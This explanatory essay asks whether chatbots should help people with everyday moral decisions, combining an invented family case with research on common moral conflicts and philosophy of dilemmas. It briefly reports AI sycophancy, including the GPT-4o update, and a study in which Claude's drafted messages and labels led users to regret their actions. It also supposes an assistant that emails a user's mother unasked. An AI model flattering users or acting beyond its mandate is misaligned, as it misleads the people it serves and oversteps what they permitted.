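# Should AI Systems Help People with Everyday Moral Decisions?

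## What counts as helping someone with a moral decision?

An everyday moral decision is a choice in ordinary life in which a person is unsure what is right or finds it hard to do what is right. Most people take such choices to someone they know, and some now also take them to chatbots. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* opens with two such questions: whether to tell a friend about a cheating boyfriend, and whether to step in when someone makes an off-colour joke. Moral decision support is any help with such a decision, from a single useful fact to a verdict.

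An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Dana's brother has lost his job and is borrowing money from their mother, who doesn't know he lost it. He has made Dana promise not to tell her. Then their mother asks Dana whether he is all right. Dana tells a chatbot the story and asks what she should do.

### Four difficulties behind one question

At least four different difficulties could lie behind Dana's question, and help with one may be useless for another.

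Dana may simply lack facts. She doesn't know how much her brother has borrowed, whether their mother can spare it, or whether he has a job interview on Thursday. Another week of silence looks fairly harmless if the sums are small and he is close to finding work, but not if their mother is lending out of her rent money. People have long argued about how much moral uncertainty comes from missing facts. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting the Germans, who had killed his brother, and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. Some readers think the student is stuck only because he can't foresee whether he would make any difference as a soldier. Others think his two obligations weigh the same, so he would still be stuck even with a perfect forecast. Most of the facts Dana lacks aren't on the internet, but her brother knows them.

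Dana's obligations may conflict. Even if she learned everything about the loans, she would still be bound by her word to her brother and would still owe her mother an honest answer to a direct question. Both are relational obligations, which are duties a person owes someone because of their relationship.

Dana may instead know what is right and be tempted not to do it. Perhaps she worked out days ago that she has to tell her brother she won't cover for him any longer, but can't face the argument. She then needs courage, or help with how to begin. A list of points on both sides could even do harm by giving her new reasons to delay. Researchers often call this sort of case moral conflict. Singer, Kreuzpointner and colleagues (2019), in *Decision-making in everyday moral conflict situations*, built a scale of 40 short stories, each ending in a choice between an altruistic and an egoistic act.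 In one, a man offers a good price in cash for an old car, and the seller, who knows what honesty requires, can mention the failing radiator or say nothing. Researchers can learn much more from the answers about people's readiness to do the right thing than about how they work out what it is.

Finally, Dana and the people around her may agree on every fact and still disagree about what is right. Dana may believe that a promise between adults is binding, while her aunt may believe that a son has no right to keep secrets from the mother who pays his bills. A chatbot that gives Dana an answer here, however politely, takes a side in a family argument.

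These difficulties overlap, and Dana would type much the same message in all four cases. A friend might guess from her voice that she has already decided and is frightened, but the chatbot usually has only the text. So a good part of helping Dana is finding out what she is having trouble with.

### Conflict and dilemma

A person faces a moral conflict when she has moral reasons for actions that she cannot all do. Philosophers often use "moral dilemma" for something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the conditions: morality requires the person to do each of two actions, she can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In such a dilemma, she does wrong whatever she does.

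Plato's *Republic* describes a moral conflict that isn't a strict dilemma because it fails the last condition. Someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind and wants it back. Repaying debts matters, but protecting people from harm matters more here, and the borrower can return the weapon once the friend recovers.

Dana's case is clearly a conflict, but whether it is a strict dilemma is doubtful and depends on the details. If the loans are using up her mother's rent money, most people would probably say that protecting her mother overrides the promise. If they amount to a few bags of groceries, the promise can perhaps stand for now. No fixed ranking of promise-keeping and harm-prevention can settle the matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, sometimes the harm is mild and the promise very important. A chatbot therefore needs to know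 the particulars of Dana's situation to help her.

Philosophers still dispute whether strict dilemmas exist. AI researchers mostly ignore this dispute and use "dilemma" for any moral conflict, even a small one. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in AI models, includes a dilemma about whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness.

Some conflicts also become easier to resolve once somebody thinks of another option. Dana writes as though she could only tell her mother or stay silent, but she could first ask her brother to release her from the promise, or tell her mother to ask him. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added such alternatives to 307 two-way dilemmas. Some were compromises and others reframed the problem. The additions shifted the judgments of both people and AI models,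 with a consistent preference for the compromises. That is a reason to want a helper who can think of alternatives, but a popular compromise may still be wrong. If Dana says "You should ask him yourself," an attentive mother will realize that something is wrong, which is half of what Dana promised not to reveal.

### A ladder of help

Help with a moral decision comes in several strengths. The ladder below orders them, roughly, by how much of the judging Dana hands over.

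1. Supplying facts: the chatbot explains what unemployment benefits her brother might claim and how he would apply.
2. Asking questions: it asks Dana whether her mother could manage if the money never came back.
3. Laying out considerations: it sets her promise beside her mother's interest in knowing what she is paying for, and notes what each choice might do to her brother's trust.
4. Recommending: it suggests that Dana give her brother until Sunday to tell their mother himself, and explains why.
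5. Deciding: Dana asks it to settle the matter and does what it replies.
6. Writing the message: it drafts the text to her mother, and Dana sends it unchanged.

Some philosophers have proposed an artificial moral advisor, a system that would tell Dana what she morally ought to do. Both this advisor and Delphi, an earlier research system for moral judgments, belong at the level of recommending or above.

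OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wants it to help users without recommending an option, at least for large personal choices. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the aim as "guiding—not deciding". When a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT is supposed to ask questions and weigh pros and cons without giving an answer. This is what OpenAI intends, and ChatGPT may behave differently. A chatbot can also steer someone without recommending anything, for example by asking Dana about her mother's savings but never about her brother's state of mind. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, warns against steering users with an agenda. But a chatbot can steer users even without an agenda, because any choice of questions will favor some considerations over others.

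Whether the chatbot is recommending or deciding depends mostly on how Dana responds, since it may produce the same sentence in both cases. "Give him until Sunday" is a recommendation if she argues with it, but if she just obeys, she has let the chatbot decide. A developer can encourage people to argue with the advice, but they have to do it themselves.

Writing the message is at the top of the ladder, but it doesn't always take over more of the decision than a recommendation would. Dana may have done all her thinking already and want help only with the wording. On the other hand, the words she sends to her mother are the act itself, and people sometimes notice afterwards that the words weren't theirs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where both lead authors worked at the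 time. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The same study helps show what can go wrong on each rung. A person can end up believing something false, making value judgments that aren't really hers, or acting against her own values. For Dana, the first might be a mistake about benefits. The second might be concluding that her brother is "toxic", a label that Sharma and colleagues saw Claude apply to people it knew only from the user's account. The third might be sending her mother a cold, well-phrased text that Dana would never have written. The researchers rated severe risks of these kinds as rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were substantially higher in personal matters such as relationships. They don't regard deferring to someone else as harmful in itself.

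Intimacy is a kind of help that doesn't fit on the ladder. Scientific American points out that people who ask for moral advice often want it more than instruction. Dana may mainly want someone who knows her brother to agree that he has put her in a rotten position.

### Where a chatbot's advice comes from

Dana's chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train on text to produce replies in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, describes several stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an immense number of examples from across the internet, presumably including how people write about brothers, debts and broken promises. In post-training, the developer refines the model. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards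 replies that people prefer and penalises replies that they don't. Commonly the developer trains a second model to predict those preferences and uses its scores as the reward. Developers also write down the character they want the model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and states that the document plays a crucial part in training. The answer Dana gets has therefore been influenced by a great many people who have never met her family.

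People tend to like agreement, so training that rewards what they prefer can encourage a known problem called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the case supports. A sycophantic model praises Dana's loyalty if she writes that a promise is a promise, and her honesty if she writes that her mother deserves the truth. Either way, her own leaning now seems to have an outside opinion behind it, and she may well be worse off than if she hadn't asked. The danger is greatest when her difficulty is temptation, because then she needs help resisting that leaning.

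A written rule against flattery doesn't reliably prevent it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's own specification prohibits this. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. Anthropic has since tried to measure sycophancy in conversations where people ask Claude for personal guidance. Its automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold a position when challenged, keep praise in proportion to merit, and speak frankly. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, probably the category closest to Dana's. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half the rate of its predecessor in relationship guidance. Anthropic was evaluating its own models, so the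 percentages deserve some caution, but the drop suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy through training.

### Advising a person and acting alone

Helping someone with a moral decision is different from making moral choices in one's own actions. *MoReBench* covers both separately. In 58.6% of its 1,000 scenarios, the model is a "Moral Advisor" who guides a person, and in the rest it is a "Moral Agent", such as a research system that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. In Dana's case, the agent would be an assistant with access to her email that finds out about the loans and writes to her mother unasked. A system's good advice to Dana would be poor evidence about whether it might do that. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", but a system could meet that standard in its own conduct and still be a clumsy adviser, as some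 good people are.

The two questions sometimes overlap. If Dana asks the chatbot to write "He's fine, work is going well", it has to either write a lie or decline, which is a question about its own conduct as well as her decision. But Dana mostly needs advice from it.

Anthropic concedes that many questions remain open about what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it. Two come first when the guidance is moral. One is whether this help is a legitimate aim for AI developers, or whether a chatbot should send Dana back to her brother, her mother and her friends. The other is what a system would have to understand to give useful help with a conflict like hers, including what she didn't think to type.

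## What moral conflicts do people actually face?

A developer who wants a chatbot to help people like Dana needs to know how many of them there are. Research on moral judgment has been little help, because so much of it uses the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Hardly anyone will ever face that choice. Some researchers have therefore studied the conflicts that people do face, by reading what they post online, sending questions to their phones or recording them as they talk.

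### Conflicts that people post online

The largest collection of everyday moral conflicts comes from "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), a forum on Reddit. Users describe a conflict they were in and ask whether they were in the wrong. Strangers reply with a verdict, usually "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole", and give their reasons. They can also decide that everyone behaved badly, or that nobody did. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 of these posts and about 11 million comments, written between April 2018 and July 2021.

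The researchers wanted to draw their categories from the posts rather than from a moral theory. Three of them read about 400 posts and listed what people worried about, then tried the list on 100 more posts and revised it. The final list has 29 types, each describing something a person may have done wrong. They grouped the types into six themes to make the list easier to read.

| Theme | Types |
|---|---|
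| Fairness and proportionality | Procedural, distributive and reciprocal fairness; behavioural underreaction and overreaction |
| Feelings | Private emotion; emotional underreaction and overreaction |
| Harm and offence | Unintended, intentional, allowed and risked harm |
| Honesty | Concealment; revelation; misrepresentation; secret violation; cheating; reporting and not reporting someone to authority |
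| Relational obligation | Relational omission, transgression, demand and prohibition; broken promise |
| Social norms | Public transgression; stealing; privacy violation; impoliteness; judgmentalness |

In a relational omission, someone doesn't do what another person expects of her because of their relationship. The post that fitted this type best was about failing to hang up other people's clothes after taking them out of the washing machine. In a relational transgression, someone does, or wants to do, something the other person disapproves of. In a relational demand, someone expects something of the other person. For example, one poster wondered whether he could expect his girlfriend to lint-roll his jacket.

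The 369,161 posts were too many to read closely, so the researchers recruited 1,227 people to label 5,090 of them and trained a language model, RoBERTa, to label the rest. Nearly all of the 5,090 posts had at least three readers. Each reader ticked every type that applied and gave each one points for how well it fitted. A type's score was its share of all the points that a post's readers gave. If they gave 16 points altogether and nine went to privacy violation, that type scored 9/16, or about 0.56. The researchers trained RoBERTa to predict these scores from the text and ran it on the other 364,071 posts. They chose a cut-off for each type and counted a post as containing that type if its score was higher.

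The model's scores correlated with the readers' scores at 0.51 on average on posts it hadn't seen in training, compared with 0.58 for a single human reader. So the model was nearly as good as one more reader, but readers agree only moderately about what a moral problem consists of. The percentages that follow are estimates.

Relational transgression was the most common type, in 44.2% of posts. Behavioural overreaction appeared in 35.7%, relational omission in 24.0%, unintended harm in 22.9% and rudeness in 21.2%. These add up to more than 100% because one post can contain several types. Psychologists have paid little attention to some fairly common worries. About one post in seven concerned a truth that might hurt someone, and about one in eight concerned a private feeling, where the person had perhaps done nothing and wanted to know if it was wrong to feel that way.

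### Where Dana's case fits

Dana could post her story before doing anything, under a title beginning "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole"). If she planned to tell her mother about the lost job, readers would probably tick secret violation and broken promise, and perhaps revelation, which covers hurtful truths. If she planned to keep quiet, they would tick concealment, and also allowed harm if the loans were using up rent money. Telling her mother "He's fine, work is going well" would be misrepresentation. Her brother could post too. He expects Dana to cover for him, which is a relational demand, and he is trying to stop her from talking to their mother, which is a relational prohibition.

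The types cover Dana's story well, but they describe possible wrongs one at a time. A reader can record both sides of her conflict by ticking secret violation and allowed harm, but can't record that she can avoid one only by risking the other. Many posts have several types without such a conflict. For example, a person can be rude to her flatmate and also underpay her share of the rent. The 44.2% is therefore closer to a count of things people feel uneasy about having done, not a count of moral conflicts.

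### What strangers condemn

For each post in which the poster had done the act in question, Yudkin and colleagues calculated the share of verdicts that went against the poster, giving more weight to upvoted comments. The average share was 31%.

Cheating drew the most condemnation, at 45.3%, followed by misrepresentation at 43.2% and judgmentalness at 42.7%. The researchers hadn't expected judgmentalness to rank third, above intentional harm at 39.2%. Concealment drew 35.1%, noticeably less than outright lying. Giving away a secret was also among the most condemned acts.

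The figures don't show that people think lying is worse than hurting someone. People seldom ask a forum whether they were wrong to do something plainly cruel, so the worst harms are missing, and the researchers say they can't tell how the two would compare if the acts were equally severe. The two themes also differ only slightly overall, at 35.7% for honesty and 33.0% for harm. Nor do the averages help Dana, because someone who gives away a secret to protect her mother is counted under the same type as someone who gives one away for fun.

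Relational omission drew the least condemnation, at 23.6%. Yudkin and colleagues take this as good news for people who worry about saying no to their families, because strangers mind much less than they fear. A less cheerful explanation is that the mother who wanted a visit, or the flatmate who wanted his washing hung up, doesn't get to tell the story. Both may be true, but the second is more worrying when people consult a chatbot, because a chatbot also gets only one side of the story.

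### Family, strangers and money

The same researchers asked 100 people to rate how close 41 relationships usually are, and used software to search the posts for phrases such as "my sister" or "my manager". About four in five posts mentioned one of these relationships. The closer the relationship, the more likely the post was to involve a relational omission, transgression, demand or prohibition. With more distant people, posters worried more about following proper procedure, reporting someone to an authority and breaking social norms in public. The associations are modest (the largest standardized coefficient is 0.23), but people's moral concerns differ with closeness rather than simply growing with it.

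The conflicts people describe can differ even between two close relationships. Posts that mentioned a mother more often involved failing to do what someone expected, while those about a boyfriend more often involved expecting something of someone else. Searching for phrases is a crude method, though. It would file Dana's story under both "brother" and "mother" without showing that she owes one of them silence and the other an answer.

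In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) sorted AITA threads by subject instead. They used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts, and got 70 clusters. They read the typical words and some of the posts in each cluster, named the clusters, and merged those with the same name. The resulting 47 topics cover about 94% of the threads and include family, money, manners, pets and communication.

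Their main finding is that most threads combine at least two topics. Their example is family and money, the same combination as Dana's. To check the topics, they showed posts to 285 people and offered four topics to choose from for each post. On posts new to the model, 82% of the answers included at least one of the model's top two topics. People picked 1.75 topics per post on average, but only 1.43 when two of the four were random. So the number of topics people see in a conflict depends partly on which topics they are offered, and saying that "most" threads combine topics may be a little strong.

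Some topics appear together more often than chance would predict. Race and jokes are an unsurprising example. Restaurants and music are another, although neither has much to do with morality. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that such conflicts arise from background expectations about how people should behave. A chatbot that looked only for words like "duty" or "wrong" would presumably miss many of them.

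They also compared the moral vocabulary in posts and top-voted comments. In threads about family and religion, posters often used the language of both loyalty and sanctity, while commenters concentrated on sanctity. This result is only suggestive because it comes from counting dictionary words, but it fits the common experience of asking a friend about one problem and hearing that the real problem is another.

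### Who posts, and who doesn't

AITA posts are an odd sample of a whole population's moral conflicts. About 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29, and the posts are in English. The forum is meant for non-violent conflicts, and Yudkin and colleagues kept only posts with at least five comments, which excluded stories that drew little response. People leave out what they are too ashamed to tell even anonymously. They also don't post about behavior they have never questioned, so a son who takes his mother's money too easily may never write about it, though his sister may have a lot to say.

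The forum's question also introduces bias. Most posters ask whether they were to blame for something they have already done, whereas Dana wants to know what to do next. Asking whether someone is an "asshole" also invites a judgment of their character more than of the act. In 2019, 55% of the threads that Nguyen and colleagues collected ended with "not the asshole", and some of those posters probably wanted to be cleared of blame. These biases affect AI research as well as psychology, because Delphi's developers used parts of AITA to train it, and other researchers compare AI models' judgments with the forum's verdicts.

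Yudkin and colleagues addressed some of these worries by surveying people who hadn't chosen to post anything. They asked 550 adults, matched to the US census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. They discarded 40 replies that were too short or came from ChatGPT, including several with the same story about a birthday party. Another 144 people coded the remaining 510 using the same 29 types.

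The types that were common on AITA were mostly common in this sample too, with a correlation of 0.73. Relational omissions, transgressions and demands were among the top four in both. Readers also tended to judge people more in the wrong for the kinds of things that AITA condemns (a correlation of 0.68). The main pattern therefore probably doesn't come from Reddit's young users or the rude wording of AITA's question.

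The 510 stories differed from the AITA posts. Unintended harm was the most common type of conflict in the stories, ahead of relational transgression. Privacy violations appeared in more than 10% of the stories but only 2.3% of AITA posts. People may be reluctant to tell a forum that they read their partner's messages. Part of the gap may also come from the coding, because people coded the stories and a model coded nearly all the AITA posts.

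The check can't remove every bias. The participants still chose which story to tell, told it from their own side, and could only report conflicts where they had noticed something was wrong.

### Asking people during the day

Researchers can get around the problems of memory and storytelling with experience sampling, which prompts people several times a day to report what has just happened to them. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues did this with 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada for *Morality in everyday life* (2014). Participants received five signals a day on their phones for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each time, they reported whether they had done, been the target of, seen or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, with "none of the above" as an option.

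The participants sent in 13,240 reports, 28.9% of which contained a moral or immoral event. Good and bad events were about equally common. People reported doing good more often than doing wrong, but they were more than twice as likely to hear about bad deeds as good ones.

Hofmann and colleagues sorted the events using the five categories of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), plus liberty. They added honesty and self-discipline based on participants' own descriptions. Care and harm made up 50.6% of the events, followed by fairness at 13.9% and honesty at 12.8%. Loyalty made up only 4.8%.

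Loyalty is a narrower idea than family obligation, which partly explains why the loyalty figure seems inconsistent with a forum full of family obligations. Yudkin and colleagues point out that someone who leaves the household's washing in a heap has let people down but hasn't been disloyal to them. People may also not think of the washing when they answer questions about morality on their phones. Their reports depend on what they count as moral, which varies somewhat from person to person. Liberals in the phone study more often mentioned fairness, liberty and honesty, and conservatives loyalty, authority and sanctity, though the differences were small.

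The 28.9% figure often cited in discussions of everyday morality is the share of survey responses that reported a moral or immoral act in the past hour, not a rate of moral conflict. Someone who holds a door for a man with a pram has done something moral without being torn about it. People can also be torn when there is no recent act to report. Dana might spend three days unsure whether to keep her brother's secret and answer "none of the above" every time, because no such act had occurred in the past hour.

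### Recording what people say

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, suspected that the phone signals had raised the number, because a person who has to say five times a day whether anything moral has happened will start looking for it. So they compared people's beliefs about their conversations to what people actually said in them.

Researchers asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, using several versions of the question. The average guess was 21.5%. Another 542 Americans had carried a phone app that automatically recorded a short snippet of sound several times an hour. Research assistants read all 50,961 transcribed snippets and found moral content in 4.7%. Finally, the researchers used a language model trained on about 7,000 hand-labelled Facebook posts to search 111,886 private status updates, and it detected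 moral content in 2.2%.

The researchers think people overestimate how often they talk about right and wrong partly because a few memorable conversations come to mind easily. People may also confuse what they said with what they only wanted to say, and they may like to think of themselves as people who talk about morality.

The 4.7% figure doesn't show that moral conflict is rare, because it misses conflicts that people are hiding. If the recorder had been running when Dana's mother asked whether he was all right and Dana answered, "I think so, he's just tired," an assistant reading the transcript would see small talk. The figure also includes affection that no one is in any doubt about. One of the researchers' examples of moral content is a person saying "I love you too sweet pea", which they class as care. Atari and colleagues accept that private moral thoughts often go unspoken, and suggest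 that self-reports and recordings may measure different parts of moral life.

The people with recorders weren't typical either. They came from four earlier studies on different subjects: meditation, women with breast cancer and their partners, recently separated people, and older adults. The researchers also didn't know who the participants were with, so the recordings can't show whether people talk about right and wrong differently depending on their company.

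### Temptations and teenagers

People who give in to temptation may not report it, and those who resist may think it too small to mention. Researchers can study this kind of conflict by using invented stories. In the stories that Singer and colleagues wrote for their scale, a moral value always conflicts with self-interest. In one, the World Cup final is on television when a friend who isn't feeling well calls and wants to meet. In another, a woman with two small children drops the contents of her purse just as the hourly bus is about to leave.

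The 200 people who tested the scale in Germany were mostly students, and those who had to choose took the altruistic option in 59.7% of cases. This figure is weak evidence of how well people behave, because participants only said what they would do, and the researchers had removed stories in which nearly everyone gave the same answer. The scale is meant for comparing people, for instance before and after stress, so it needs stories that draw different answers.

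The scale can also make a conflict between obligations look like a temptation. In one story, the speaker has promised to go to a partner's company party but now needs the time to study for an important exam. The scale scores studying as egoistic, but a student whose parents went into debt for her degree might feel she owes it to them to study. A chatbot that treated her as merely selfish would misunderstand her.

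Half the stories involve someone close, and half involve a stranger or near-stranger. Participants made the altruistic choice 60.6% of the time with close people and 58.9% with distant ones, which is not a significant difference. They rated the stories about strangers somewhat more realistic, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale against 4.4 for the others.

Nearly all of this work leaves out teenagers. Pavarini and Singh (2018), in *Pragmatic Neuroethics*, describe a diary study designed for 12- to 18-year-olds. On four days in a row, each participant got a text message linking to a short survey. They used it to report anything good or bad that they had done or seen others do in the past 24 hours, and what they had thought and felt. The researchers didn't define morality or give examples, because they wanted to learn what teenagers themselves count as good or bad.

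They made the diary anonymous because people behave better, and presumably confess less, when they feel watched. In one experiment they cite, posters of eyes in a university café halved littering. They acknowledge that keeping a moral diary may also change how a teenager behaves. Their article describes the method but reports no results, so we can't learn from it whether a 14-year-old's conflicts resemble Dana's. And like Hofmann and colleagues, they ask about good and bad deeds, so the diary would record a broken promise but not the time spent deciding whether to break it.

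### Findings that hold across methods

The studies do not establish how often people face a moral conflict. The 28.9%, 21.5%, 4.7% and 2.2% are shares of different things (reports, guesses, snippets of talk and posts), and none of them measures how often people were torn. These figures therefore can't show that demand for moral advice is huge or negligible.

Findings are more consistent about what moral conflicts involve. Hurting or looking after other people is the most common subject, or close to it, whether researchers prompt people by phone, ask them to guess, record them or ask for a story about being in the wrong. Much of the harm that troubles people is unintended. Honesty is prominent in every study that gives it its own category. Atari and colleagues didn't include that category, so their results can't show how often honesty comes up.

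The evidence on relationships is more mixed. Obligations to particular people dominate both of Yudkin and colleagues' samples, but those samples share a question and a list of types, so they aren't fully independent. Hofmann and colleagues, however, found that 64.3% of the events people did, experienced or witnessed took place in public settings, and the German students found conflicts with strangers more realistic. These findings can probably all be true. Getting too much change from a cashier is over in a minute, while a quarrel with a brother about money can go on for months, so a person is more likely to remember the quarrel when asked about a time she worried that she was in the wrong. People are also likely to tell a chatbot much more about lasting conflicts like this one.

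Closeness also affects how people react to other people's wrongdoing. Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found in *Moral punishment in everyday life* that people wanted to punish a wrongdoer less the closer they were to him, and more the closer they were to his victim. Dana is close to both her brother and their mother, so her account of him may change a good deal depending on which of them she has just spoken to.

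Nearly all of these findings come from the United States and Canada, from German students, or from an English-language forum. Yudkin and colleagues expect relational obligations to take up even more of moral life in societies that put more weight on family and group harmony, but they haven't tested this.

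## What must a helper understand about a moral conflict?

Dana owes her brother silence and her mother an honest answer, and she can't do both. Philosophers disagree about how she should choose and about what happens to the obligation she doesn't meet. Both disagreements affect what a chatbot should ask her before she decides and what it should suggest she do afterwards.

### Duties with no fixed ranking

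The British philosopher W. D. Ross wrote about conflicts like Dana's in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought it more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. Two simple solutions already existed. Immanuel Kant had held that some duties, such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, allow no exception for the sake of duties like relieving distress. G. E. Moore had held that our only duty is to produce the most good.

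Kant's rule, as Ross describes it, wouldn't help Dana much, because keeping promises and telling the truth are both strict duties. Moore's rule would give her an answer, but it treats her brother and her mother only as people she could benefit. Her brother is also the person she made a promise to, and her mother is the person who brought her up. Ross thought that such relationships create duties of their own.

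Ross called an act a prima facie duty if it would be the person's actual duty in the absence of any other morally significant feature. He listed seven kinds: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and non-maleficence (not harming others). 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) explains that all of them always carry some weight, but none always takes priority. Ross did think that the duty not to harm people is generally stricter than the duty to do them good.

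Dana's promise to her brother falls under fidelity. So does honesty to her mother, because Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie in it. Dana has therefore made promises to both of them. It also matters whether she would be harming her mother or only failing to help her. If Dana says nothing and her mother goes on lending, Dana has failed to protect her. If Dana says "He's fine, work is going well" and her mother lends him the rent money because of it, Dana has helped to cause the loss, and the stricter duty not to harm applies.

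In the chapter *What Makes Right Acts Right*, Ross used an artificial example to consider how much good would justify breaking a promise. Keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. All other effects are equal. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise. Ross thought hardly anyone really believes this, and that only a much larger difference in the good produced would justify breaking it.

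A defender of Moore can reply that the other effects are never equal. Keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in each other by some amount *x*, and breaking it weakens that trust by some amount *y*. The totals are 1,000 + *x* for keeping it and 1,001 − *y* for breaking it, so keeping it does more good. Ross answered by raising the immediate good of breaking the promise to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Subtracting *y* for the damaged trust leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, so breaking it now does more good by *z*, however small *z* is. He didn't believe people think about promises this way. He also imagined two men dying alone together, where breaking a promise can't weaken anyone else's trust but still seems wrong.

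For Dana, this means telling her mother has to do much more than slightly improve matters. Saving the rent money would probably be enough, but sparing her mother some embarrassment later probably wouldn't.

Ross admitted that he had no method for deciding which duty is weightier. He pointed out that his rivals are no better off, because someone who wants to produce the most good must still compare knowledge with pleasure, for instance, and has only an opinion to go on. This is a fair reply to Moore, but it gives Dana little help. Ross thought we can be certain that promises count, but never certain what to do in a particular conflict, so we take a "moral risk" whichever way we act. An adviser who agrees with him should sound sure that Dana's promise matters and much less sure whether she should break it.

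### What the losing duty leaves behind

Suppose Dana tells her mother and is right to do so. The promise she broke still matters, even though something more important outweighed it. Ross held that a person who justifiably breaks a promise still feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up somehow to the person she promised.

In *Ethical consistency*, Bernard Williams (1965) built his account of moral conflict around what people feel. He complained that philosophers had treated emotions as incidental, when a person's feelings in a situation matter a good deal to whether we should admire her. He compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. If Dana believes her brother is at work on Monday mornings and then sees him in a café on a Monday morning, she drops the belief and doesn't miss it. But if she wants to go to a friend's wedding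 and a concert on the same night, she can choose the wedding and still want to hear the concert. Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* explains his contrast, reason requires us to eliminate a conflict between beliefs but doesn't require us to eliminate an ethical conflict.

"Moral remainder" is the usual name for what a person still owes, or can fittingly regret, after taking the better option in a conflict. Dana's would be fairly specific. She ought to tell her brother herself that she has broken her promise, before their mother rings him, and she ought not to tell their aunt as well. Perhaps she should also help him through the conversation he was dreading, since she brought it on.

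Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), added that such guilt should be taken seriously because it motivates people to arrange their lives so that they get into fewer conflicts. Dana can't undo her promise, but the next time her brother wants her to keep a secret, she can tell him that she won't lie if their mother asks about it.

### The case for one right answer

Many philosophers think that a correct moral theory would always give a single answer, and that only a feeling would then remain. One argument for this comes from logic. Suppose that Dana ought to keep the secret, that she ought to answer her mother honestly, and that she can't do both. If two separate oughts always add up to a joint one, Dana ought to do both. But if "ought" implies "can", it's false that she ought to do both, which is a contradiction. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin,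 2023) reports that some philosophers conclude that strict dilemmas are nonsensical.

Williams avoided the contradiction by denying that oughts add up. Someone in Dana's position thinks she ought to do each of two things, but not that she ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with him about the conflict but objects that his solution also blocks sensible conclusions. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do some alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Obviously he ought to do the alternative service, but we can't derive this without adding his two oughts together. Beirlaen therefore proposes that oughts add up if, and only if, it is possible to do both things. This avoids the contradiction in Dana's case while still letting us conclude that Smith ought to do the alternative service.

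So logic alone doesn't rule out real conflicts between obligations. Williams's account is also useful in practice. He held that such conflicts come from the facts and not from the obligations themselves, since we can always imagine circumstances in which a person could meet both. Dana's brother could bring about such circumstances this afternoon by releasing her from the promise.

The objection that regret is only a feeling is harder to answer. R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished simple everyday principles, such as keeping promises, from the more careful thinking that identifies the right act when those principles conflict. In his view, a well-brought-up person will still feel bad about a promise she was right to break, and this is good because someone who felt nothing would break promises too easily. But her feeling doesn't show that she owes anyone anything. Fives (2024)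 makes a related objection to Williams, that even if obligations do conflict, he needs a further step to explain why a person should feel regret about a reason that was outweighed.

In a well-known example from Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014) observes that the driver should be moved to seek forgiveness, although everyone would tell him there is nothing to forgive. If he calmly reached that conclusion before anyone told him, we would think something was badly wrong with him. This gives Williams some support, but Sussman also notes that the virtuous response then looks confused or irrational, which is roughly what Hare's side would expect. The driver also never had to choose between two obligations, so he isn't a close match for Dana.

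In practice the two sides would give Dana much the same advice. A follower of Hare would also tell her to warn her brother and help him afterwards, because both would do some good. The two sides would disagree if making amends did no good. Suppose her brother moves abroad and never finds out that she told. On Ross's account she still owes him amends, whereas a follower of Hare would tell her to say nothing if an admission would only hurt him. Most people would probably feel that she owes him the admission, but Hare's side distrusts that feeling.

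People have some reason to distrust guilt. A woman who grew up feeling guilty whenever she refused her father anything will feel guilty about refusing him now, even if his demand is outrageous. A helper who treated all guilt as evidence of an obligation would make her life worse. It helps to ask whether she can name what she owes and to whom. Dana can do this easily, but the woman with the demanding father may not be able to.

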